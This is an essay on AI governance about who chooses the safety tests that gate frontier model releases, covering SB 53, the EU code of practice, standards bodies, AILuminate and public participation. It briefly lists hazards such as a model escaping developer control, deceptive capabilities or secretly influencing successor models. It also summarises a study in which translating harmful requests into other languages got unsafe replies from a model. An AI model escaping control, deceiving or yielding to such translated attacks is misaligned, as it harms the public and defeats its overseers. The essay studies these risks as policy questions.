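California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure, unlike the NSA's benchmark, which relies on secrecy. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

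The legislators did choose which hazards SB 53 covers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

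The developer chooses the tests and thresholds and decides whether to release the model. The state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework, but it can do little about a company that writes a weak framework and follows it. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by making a demanding promise than a vague one, which gives it an incentive to be vague.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a good argument for the light regulation in California's SB 53. If legislators act too early, they may lock in tests that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report still concludes that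 California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Some politicians want to go further. In November 2026 California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. In Congress, Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum standard and add self-improving AI systems as a category of catastrophic risk.

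### A thousand participants and a few people writing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details, and developers can either sign it or show that they comply with the Act another way. The Code's safety and security chapter is the part relevant to release gates.

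The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined four working groups. Three of the groups dealt with systemic risk, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on safeguards. The chairs published three drafts, took written comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

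Nobody voted on the text, and there was no stated rule for combining the many comments participants submitted. When comments conflicted, the chairs decided which to follow, and participants had no formal way to overrule them. This let the chairs give a good argument more weight than a popular one, but a participant whose comment was rejected could not tell whether the chairs had found it weak or had given in to someone with more influence.

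Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that developers had much better access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while many civil society groups could do little more in the meetings than type questions into an app and vote for other people's. The Act does give developers a special role, since it lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up the code and describes civil society as supporting the process. Meeting developers separately also has a practical use, because only they know which tests they can run. But the same meetings let them argue for weaker requirements.

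The list of risks narrowed along the way. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it out of the group that every signatory must assess. The final chapter has four compulsory risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A developer could therefore add discrimination or suicide to its own list, but the developer is the first to judge whether either risk is systemic.

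The developer also proposes the thresholds and chooses most of the tests, although it usually has to bring in independent evaluators. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. Public authorities in Europe and California have both built on a format that companies already used. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published theirs by the time METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

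OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers don't need the Commission's permission before each release, and its strongest powers are mainly useful once a model is on the market.

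### The UK institute works by persuasion

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before their release and found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it can't force a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute depends on the goodwill of the leading companies for access, which they see as under threat. The institute has expert knowledge but can't veto a release, and it may be careful about criticising companies whose models it wants to see next year.

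*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the institute's plan to work with developers and others on practices for building and overseeing advanced models. The institute is doing this partly because some risks now appear during development, before anyone has decided whether to release a model. Standards bodies could later turn the practices into formal standards. The institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

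This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which practices work. But it means developers help decide what good practice is, and each then decides whether to follow it. A practice that every major company finds inconvenient may be hard to get onto the list.

The institute also works with counterparts abroad. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, that has completed its first guidance on evaluation. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, warns that without common methods, companies that release the same model everywhere could face a confusing patchwork of national tests. It also gives a reason for governments to keep doing some testing themselves: they have security information that AI companies lack.

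### Consensus among countries

Formal standards come from committees with much older procedures. In Europe, the main committee for AI is JTC 21, which belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Internationally, a joint committee of ISO and IEC does this work. ISO and IEC also publish standards in other areas, including screws and information security.

The members of these committees are national standards bodies, which send delegations of experts. The experts look for consensus, which here means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. An objecting group can delay a draft for a long time, but the chair can eventually conclude that the committee has dealt with the objection fairly and move on.

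The national bodies then vote. An ISO/IEC draft passes its main vote if it meets two conditions, neither of which counts abstentions:

1. At least two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate in the committee are in favour.
2. No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Countries that do not participate in the committee can decide whether a draft passes. Suppose 24 participating countries vote, 17 in favour and 7 against. The draft meets the first condition with 71% in favour, but it fails the second because 29% of the votes are against. If four non-participating countries also vote in favour, the share against falls to exactly 25% and the draft passes.

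The second condition protects large minorities of countries rather than of people, because each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, whatever its population. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in their formal votes. Neither system gives much protection to a group that is a small minority in every country, such as people with a rare disability. A multinational company can also place employees in several national delegations.

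EU law gives consumer groups and trade unions a role in setting standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation receive public funding for this work. They can attend meetings, comment on drafts and give a formal opinion, but they can't vote. They can also try to persuade national delegations, or send experts to join them. This work takes a lot of staff time, and Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies.

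Writing standards by consensus is slow. The Commission asked in May 2023 for a set of standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the final formal vote if they had done well in the previous one, and gave a small group of experts the job of finishing the most delayed drafts. In response to the delay, the organisations moved closer to the EU code's method of letting a few experts write the text.

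JTC 21's standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so they have little direct effect on the release of a general-purpose model. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a process for assessing risks but doesn't set a pass mark for any model.

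### How a working group fixed categories and grades

In December 2024, MLCommons, an industry consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, went further than the formal committees by releasing AILuminate, a benchmark with a specific list of hazards, a set of test questions and a grading scale. A working group of people from companies, universities and civil society developed it in a little over a year.

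The group published a trial version first, with 13 hazard categories and tests for seven of them. The full version has twelve categories, and tests for all of them:

| Type of hazard | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
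| Dependent on context | Sexual content, specialised advice (for example, on health or law) |

For each category, the group wrote a standard that separates acceptable answers from violations. MLCommons then gives a model about 12,000 hidden prompts, and other AI models judge the answers. A separate set of practice prompts lets developers prepare without seeing the real test.

The grade depends on the share of answers that violate the standard. For most grades, MLCommons compares this share with the share for a reference built from smaller models that anyone can download. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives 240 violating answers to 12,000 prompts.

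| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Up to three times the reference's rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | More than 720 |

Only the top grade is an absolute standard. "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference, which helps people compare products but doesn't establish that the model is safe enough. If the reference were worse, the same model could get a better grade without changing.

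AILuminate can't block anything by itself, though a developer could decide not to release a model graded below "Good", or a hospital could refuse to buy one. Its list is much closer than any government list to the concerns of the crisis-line director from the first section. Suicide and self-harm is a separate category, and a person can fail a model on it without arguing that thousands might die. But the first version used single prompts, so it didn't test the long conversations the director would want tested.

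### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leading American developers, are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said how it would enforce its standards.

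Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the US. He modeled the body on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers.

FINRA, the template for the present plan, works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers must belong to it by law. The present plan lacks both federal oversight and compulsory membership. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, a member could leave the new authority rather than comply with a standard it sets.

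It's not yet clear who would be allowed to join. Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not among the three founders. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those labs and has its own reasons to object, but the concern is reasonable, because a test that costs several million dollars to run might be a minor expense for Google but a serious barrier for a smaller developer.

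The best arguments for self-regulation are practical. The people who know how to test these models mostly work for the companies that build them. Large-scale testing requires a lot of computing power, and Hassabis thinks industry would probably have to provide most of the money. Companies can also revise a test much faster than a legislature can revise a law. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, already describes common practices in testing for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. An authority could turn such descriptions into standards.

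The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* criticizes letting companies fund their own evaluators, comparing them to the banks that paid for ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by having more public than industry members on its board, but public members can develop conflicts too. The article adds that people won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

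It proposes separating three tasks: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would fund shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but not the definitions. This is better than a single industry-funded authority because choosing the standard depends more on values than building the tools does, and the tools need the most money. But someone would still have to choose the people who write the definitions, and neutral funding wouldn't make them representative.

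The White House has chosen a voluntary route. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The agreement has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

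The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If they keep to this schedule and the Standards Authority opens in 2027, they will hire their first auditors before there is an authority to certify them.

### Four methods compared

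Governments and standards bodies choose tests in four ways, which they sometimes combine. A committee can seek consensus, a working group can let interested people do the drafting, a public authority can appoint experts, or one official can decide.

| | Speed | Expertise | Openness | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (JTC 21, ISO/IEC) | Years | Broad, but uneven | Public can comment on drafts; only countries vote | Companies that can afford to send many experts |
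| Open working group (AILuminate) | A little over a year | Strong on measurement | Many kinds of people can help to write the text | Members whose employers pay for their time |
| Appointed experts (EU code) | About ten months | Strong, and easy to choose for the task | Wide consultation, but no vote | Private access to the people writing |
| Single official (NSA) | 60 days to set up the process | Deep on cyberattacks, with access to secrets | Almost none | The agency's own priorities, with no outside check |

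The differences in speed are a little misleading. The executive order allowed 60 days for a benchmarking process on one hazard and a voluntary framework, while JTC 21 is writing a set of standards that must work across many industries. Still, a three-year procedure is a poor way to choose tests for models that change every few months. Consensus is better suited to things that last, such as how to document a test or what makes an evaluator independent.

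Expertise and regulatory capture are hard to separate because so few people know this field well. Ziosi helped lead the EU code's working group on risk assessment before contributing to the report on California's law. Another of that report's authors has since joined Anthropic, a third works for the California office that receives incident reports under the law, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. None of this is improper, and a government that refused to hire anyone with industry connections would have few qualified people to choose from. But it does mean that the term "independent expert" often fits someone's current job but not their whole career.

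An open process also matters less if the body running it has no power over releases. The crisis-line director could have helped MLCommons write its standard for answers about suicide, but a bad grade doesn't stop a release. She could have commented on the EU code, which has legal force behind it, but suicide isn't one of its four compulsory risks. She has no part in the NSA's process, which covers only cyberattacks. So far, the bodies with the most influence over releases have mostly chosen short lists of catastrophic hazards, while MLCommons, whose longer list includes suicide, can only publish grades.

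## Deciding who has a say, and who is left out

Before people can vote on a suite of tests, somebody has to decide who the voters are. Suppose a company wants to ask whether its suite should include long conversations about suicide. It could ask its safety staff, its paying customers or a sample of the general public. A vote alone can't settle which group to ask, because the company would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem.

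*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes the same problem for AI systems meant to follow society's values. The designers have to decide whose values count, how to identify them, and how to combine them. They can't make these decisions by consulting society's values, because the decisions determine what society's values turn out to be. A vote on release tests involves the same decisions, so whoever organises it has some power over the result before voting starts.

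Some choices about who gets a say are still better than others. The political theorist F. G. Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't resolve disputes about who belongs to the group that decides. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that this confuses a method with an ideal. A method such as majority voting can't choose its own voters, but if the ideal behind it is that people should influence decisions that affect them, anyone can use that ideal to criticise a particular list of voters.

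### Four principles for choosing the voters

Arrhenius defends that ideal, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. In one of his examples, the US government can test a nuclear bomb over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it to Mexico. It holds a referendum, and American voters choose the border. If only citizens are entitled to a say, nobody can object to the vote. The example fits release gates quite well, because a pandemic started with a model's help would also cross borders.

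Critics object that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that this makes it unworkable as an everyday procedure, but thinks it can still serve as a standard for judging procedures. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in a book on democratic inclusion, raises a deeper objection that a decision can greatly affect people without giving them a right to make it. For example, job candidates don't vote on whom a university hires, and rejected suitors don't vote on whom somebody marries. It is more plausible, according to the chapter, that decision-makers should usually take affected people's interests into account, whether or not those people get a vote. A developer could do this by adding a test for a group that has no vote, but it would need to know what the group is worried about.

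A rival principle, which gives a say to everyone who has to obey the resulting rules, works badly for a safety gate because it leaves out people the gate should protect. For example, a pensioner who loses his savings to a scammer using an AI model never agreed to the developer's usage policy and isn't subject to it.

Voters chosen for their expertise may make better decisions. *Who Should Decide?* gives the example of university teachers, who normally set the exams for their own courses because this tends to produce the best exams. Similarly, an AI developer knows its model better than anyone else. But teachers don't usually make money when their students pass, so the comparison supports letting experts choose the evaluations more than it supports letting the developer choose them.

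Finally, the people who would pay for a mistake have a good reason to test carefully. But companies can shift liability by contract. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are worse placed to spot risks. If votes followed liability, a small clinic could get a vote on tests it has no means of judging.

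| Principle | Who gets a say over a model used worldwide | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Almost everyone, including people who never use AI | Hardly anyone |
| Subject to the rules | Users bound by the usage policy, and developers bound by the law | Victims of what other people do with the model |
| Expertise | Virologists, security researchers, psychologists, specialists in measurement | People who know a harm from experience but have no recognised expertise |
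| Liability | Developers, businesses that build on the model, perhaps insurers | Most of the people whom the model might injure |

*Who Should Decide?* argues that no single principle for choosing who decides can work everywhere, because the right choice depends on what a practice is for and what is feasible. That seems right for release gates. They are meant to prevent harm without needlessly withholding something useful, which requires both technical knowledge and some view of which harms matter, and these can come from different people.

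### What experts can and can't settle

The case for leaving the whole choice to experts is strong. Only virologists can properly judge a virology test, so a panel of ordinary citizens would have to take their word for it. Some tests also need to stay secret, since a detailed set of questions about pathogens or software flaws could help an attacker. Decisions may also be urgent, and no citizens' panel could have met in the few days between Astra's worrying test results and OpenAI's announcement.

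These are good reasons for experts to write the questions and interpret urgent results. They are weaker reasons for experts to choose the list of hazards, because a suite also determines which harms count. The list doesn't have to be secret or change quickly, and the leading companies already publish theirs.

The biology gate on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, where classifiers block dangerous requests, involves both kinds of question:

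| Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|
| How much further would a novice get with the model than with a search engine? | How much extra risk of an attack is acceptable? |
| How often do the classifiers miss a dangerous request? | Should a rare catastrophe count for more than its average death toll? |
| How many legitimate biologists do they block? | How much delayed research is a fair price for protection? |

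People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what should gate a release. In an invented example, stricter classifiers would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, preventing an average of 100 deaths a year. They would also slow medical research, causing 150 deaths a year. Someone who only counts expected deaths would reject the classifiers, but someone who thinks society should give extra weight to avoiding catastrophes might want them. More virology research wouldn't show that either person is wrong.

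The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The committee's list of ten gaps in British AI safety policy begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. Having the government decide would give British voters an indirect say. But the committee notes that companies based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the advanced models.

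There is also a practical argument for including outsiders. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues that companies and countries would slow down together if each trusted the others to do so. Evaluators who work for the labs and use the labs' own thresholds can't create that trust. Landemore and Tang call for a citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. This might make a slowdown more credible, although rival governments would still have to agree on who runs the assembly.

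### Who is usually missing

The people who choose tests now are mostly company staff, officials and experts from a few rich countries. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, observes that the vast majority of states take no direct part in much of the international discussion. It suggests that the strongest argument for including them may be that it would make the rules more effective, because bad actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply.

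There is a similar gap inside companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind only 10% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and that 10% was for drawing on outside research and industry forums. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that the perspectives of affected communities are often absent from red-teaming or included only as a token. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a test can satisfy several powerful groups and still miss what matters most to affected communities.

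The table gives one illustration of a test that each missing group might add.

| Group | A test it might add |
|---|---|
| Speakers of under-tested languages | Dangerous requests that native speakers write, with slang and mixed languages |
| People outside the US, UK and EU | Questions about local elections, laws and health services |
| Children | Long conversations in which the user gradually reveals that he or she is 12 |
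| Workers | Whether the model recommends disciplining employees on weak evidence |
| Non-users | Whether the model helps make sexual images of a real person or impersonate a relative |
| Small developers | How often the safeguards block ordinary requests from products built on the model |
| Future people | Whether the model can secretly influence how its successors behave |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has already heard evidence of AI systems flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and of people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The workers who write and label test cases also have a stake in a release gate, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) counts them as essential stakeholders because evaluations depend on so much of their labour. They may well be the first to notice that a category makes no sense.

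Giving more people a say won't always lead to more tests. A small developer that has to pass the same tests as Google might vote for a cheaper set, and its interest in lower costs is legitimate even if it conflicts with a safety campaigner's interests.

Small children and future people can't vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking people whose job is to represent those who can't easily give feedback, including animals. Someone who represents children can talk to them and later find out whether the tests helped. Nobody today can ask people born in 2100 whether their representative got it right, so representing future people relies mostly on argument.

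### Evidence from under-tested languages

The best-documented omission is language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model tested was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model anyone can download, and a second AI model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests about copyright because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even if it didn't refuse.

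In English, the model gave no unsafe replies to the remaining 75 requests. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries. Most of the unsafe replies were to requests with extra context, with 24 out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for plain requests.

A company that tested only in English would have given this model a perfect score. Still, the experiment has serious limits:

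- It covers one model, which is small and already old, so the rates say little about today's leading models.
- No native speaker checked the labels. The Yoruba result for requests with context, 24%, comes from just six replies.
- The 375 requests are five translations of the same 75, so they are weaker evidence than 375 separate requests would be.
- Translation errors may account for some of the gap. When Gaikwad kept only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, the rate for each language moved by at most 2.4 percentage points, but there was no similar check on the labelling.

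Gaikwad treats the figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses the slang and local references that real attackers use. That may be right, but labelling errors could make them too high or too low.

Gaikwad also describes two projects with similar findings. MM-ART, an automated testing method, detected up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English prompts. Because that comparison changes both language and length, language alone may account for much less of the increase. UbuntuGuard is built on queries from 155 African experts in various fields. Its creators found that benchmarks centred on English overstate how safe models are in other languages, and that protections learned in one language only partly carry over to another. UbuntuGuard is better evidence on who should take part, because the experts wrote the queries themselves instead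 of translating somebody else's.

Gaikwad argues more broadly that automated testing can search a list of harms very thoroughly but rarely reveals that something is missing from the list. The experiment doesn't really test this, since it used an existing American list and involved no outside evaluators. The claim rests more on history. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so even sound trials could provide little evidence about how a drug would work in women. In 1993, the regulator issued new guidance that made including women a standing expectation.

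Gaikwad agrees that it helps when companies fix such gaps after release, but points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. The people who could fix a harm that occurs in Yoruba are therefore less likely to hear about it, so Yoruba speakers can be left out of both the tests and the later fixes.

The problem could be partly remedied with little effort. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a laptop, and every benchmark could at least come with a list of the languages and countries it covers. Developers do run some tests in other languages, although Anthropic's multilingual tests of Mythos 5.1 apparently did not gate its release.

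### What happened when organisers asked the public

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, has run several of the largest attempts to involve the public in AI evaluation. Most of what follows comes from its own publications.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Compared pairs of statements about AI safety | A ranking of 136 statements |
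| Public constitution, with Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans | Helped write principles for a model's behaviour | A model trained on the principles |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | Took part in six structured discussions | A record of shared and conflicting priorities |
| Political bias, 2025 | About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives | Discussed what counts as bias in an AI model | 400 prompts and 107 criteria |
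| Samiksha, 2025 | Paid workers across India | Wrote and rated questions on health, farming, education and law | More than 25,000 questions in 11 languages |

The exercise on risk priorities comes closest to choosing a suite of evaluations, because its organisers set out to learn which risks the public wanted to measure. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants ranked oversight, public understanding and good governance above any specific risk, with misuse the highest of the specific risks. The top statement was about people relying too heavily on technology they don't understand. None of the three leading companies' main frameworks has a threshold for this, and the organisers recommended new tests for overreliance.

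OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It met six of the participants and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but it didn't promise to make any release depend on the outcome.

Since then, the organisation has built Weval, a platform where people without technical training can turn their concerns into tests. Each test has prompts, a scoring guide and a procedure for checking it, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*. One test, written with mental health professionals, covers suicidal users, child safety and symptoms of psychosis, which is close to what the crisis-line director from the first section would ask for. In another, from Sri Lanka, most models gave generic and irrelevant answers to practical questions about the 2025 local elections.

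The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* states that these evaluations influenced safety decisions and "release planning" in 2025, but it doesn't name a model whose release changed or a test that became a gating evaluation. The public constitution described in the Project's *Alignment Assemblies* had the clearest effect on a model, but it shaped how the model behaves, not which tests it must pass. A newer campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants community assemblies to have a central place in international AI governance. It has published proposals and is still designing the assemblies.

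The public has produced usable priorities and tests, but there is no documented case of either changing a release gate. This fits the usual complaint that participation is tokenistic. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 26 organisations whose guidance encourages using participation to shift decision-making power. Consultation alone doesn't shift that power, because a company can listen to people's views without acting on them.

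Participation also takes time and money. The 2023 survey ran for two weeks, but its report came out four months later, a long time compared with the gap between model releases. Samiksha needed more than 100,000 human ratings. Consulting the public about every model is therefore impractical, but it is much easier to justify for a standing list of hazards or a set of tests that developers can reuse.

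### A ledger that could give participants some power

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a way to connect public input to decisions. A "participation ledger" is a shared record that links each contribution to whatever changed because of it. The idea comes from city planning, and one example goes roughly like this:

1. Residents at a workshop notice that an AI image tool leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a planned square.
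2. The ledger records their complaint, along with what they agreed to and what they were paid.
3. The tool's developers make a fix and link it to the complaint.
4. They turn the complaint into a test that they can repeat on every later version.
5. If a later version fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to pause that use of the tool until someone fixes it.

People who contribute a useful test can also earn credits, which an organisation may convert into payment. Applied to release gates, the fourth step adds a test to the suite and the fifth gives the community a veto.

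However, the veto works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, so a city could stop its own planners from using a model but couldn't stop the developer from releasing it. A large government buyer could perhaps have more influence over the developer by writing the tests into its contracts.

Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani checked that a computer can validate sample entries and compared the design with documents from four city projects. Only one project reported how it paid participants, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. These gaps in record-keeping don't show that better records would give anyone more influence. Mushkani acknowledges that organisations might fill in the forms without giving up any power, that people might submit poor contributions to collect credits, and that the records could expose participants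 to surveillance.

### Choosing the voters to get the result

Once participation has real consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. Baum points out that strategic voting is only one way to do this. An organiser can also change whose views count, ask loaded questions or group the votes to favour a particular result.

An organiser can steer the result without doing anything that looks unfair. Suppose a suite has room for one more test, either on cyberattacks or on conversations about suicide, and earlier polls suggest that 35% of business customers, 48% of all users and 62% of the general public support the suicide test. A developer that prefers the cyberattack test can consult its users, which sounds reasonable, and get the answer it wants. Baum describes this as choosing an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason.

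The wording and the options also affect who has a say. In the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and removed those they couldn't act on, including one that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. There is no sign of bad faith, and the five most popular statements all came from participants. But people who wanted no releases under any conditions couldn't vote for that. The survey also had no participants under 18, so children had no direct say.

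More direct methods include giving people the wrong date for a vote or making it hard for them to take part. Baum also suggests that if AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could win a vote by making millions of copies of one that agreed with them.

Changing who counts isn't always wrong, and Baum cites the campaign for women's right to vote as an example of a good change. But this raises the boundary problem again, because telling good changes from bad ones requires a standard that doesn't come from the vote itself.

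Random selection makes manipulation harder. Conitzer and colleagues recommend drawing on methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim for a small group that resembles the whole population. Someone still has to choose which traits the group should match. The 2023 survey matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but even a perfectly matched sample of 1,000 will contain, on average, only one member of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. If that group faces a special risk from a model, the organisers would have to deliberately invite more of its members. They should announce that choice before they know which tests are on the ballot.

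## Choosing a limited set of tests

Once a panel's membership is settled, the panel still has to choose its tests, and it rarely has the resources to run all of them. The choice is like electing a committee, except that some tests take more resources than others. Its closest match in social choice theory is participatory budgeting, in which a city's residents vote on how to spend part of the city's money.

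Suppose a panel of twelve people has $1.2 million to spend on gating evaluations. Both the people and the prices are invented.

| Members | Tests they approve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six security specialists | Biology | $400,000 |
| | Cyber | $300,000 |
| | Automated AI research | $300,000 |
| | Loss of control | $200,000 |
| Three consumer advocates | Child safety | $150,000 |
| | Fraud | $150,000 |
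| Three language representatives | Multilingual safety | $250,000 |

All seven tests would cost $1.75 million, so the panel has to leave out at least one. On a real panel the groups would overlap more, since a security specialist may well care about child safety too. Keeping the groups separate makes it easier to see what each rule does.

### Funding the most popular tests first

The simplest rule is to fund the tests with the most approvals until the money runs out. The specialists' four tests have six approvals each, and no other test has more than three. The four cost exactly $1.2 million, so the specialists get everything they asked for and the other six members get nothing. A model could then pass every test while giving children terrible advice or answering dangerous requests in Yoruba.

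The specialists can do this without a majority, as long as they outnumber each of the other groups. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes the same problem in an imaginary city with four districts, where residents vote only for projects near their homes. The most populous district wins the entire $400,000 budget, and the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing. Most cities that let residents vote on a budget use some version of this rule.

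### What a small group deserves

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) gives a minimum standard for doing better. Suppose for now that all tests cost the same and the suite has four places. Twelve members divided by four places is three, so any three members who agree on a test have a claim to one place. A suite provides justified representation if, whenever three or more members all approve the same test, at least one of them approves a test in the suite.

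The specialists' four tests fail this standard for two groups. The three consumer advocates all approve the child safety and fraud tests, but the suite includes no test that any of them approves. The three language representatives also agree on a test and have none they approve in the suite. A suite fails if at least three supporters of an omitted test have no approved test in the suite, which is easy to check by counting them for each omitted test. Aziz and colleagues show that some suite always passes, but that choosing the tests with the most approvals can produce one that fails whenever there are at least three places.

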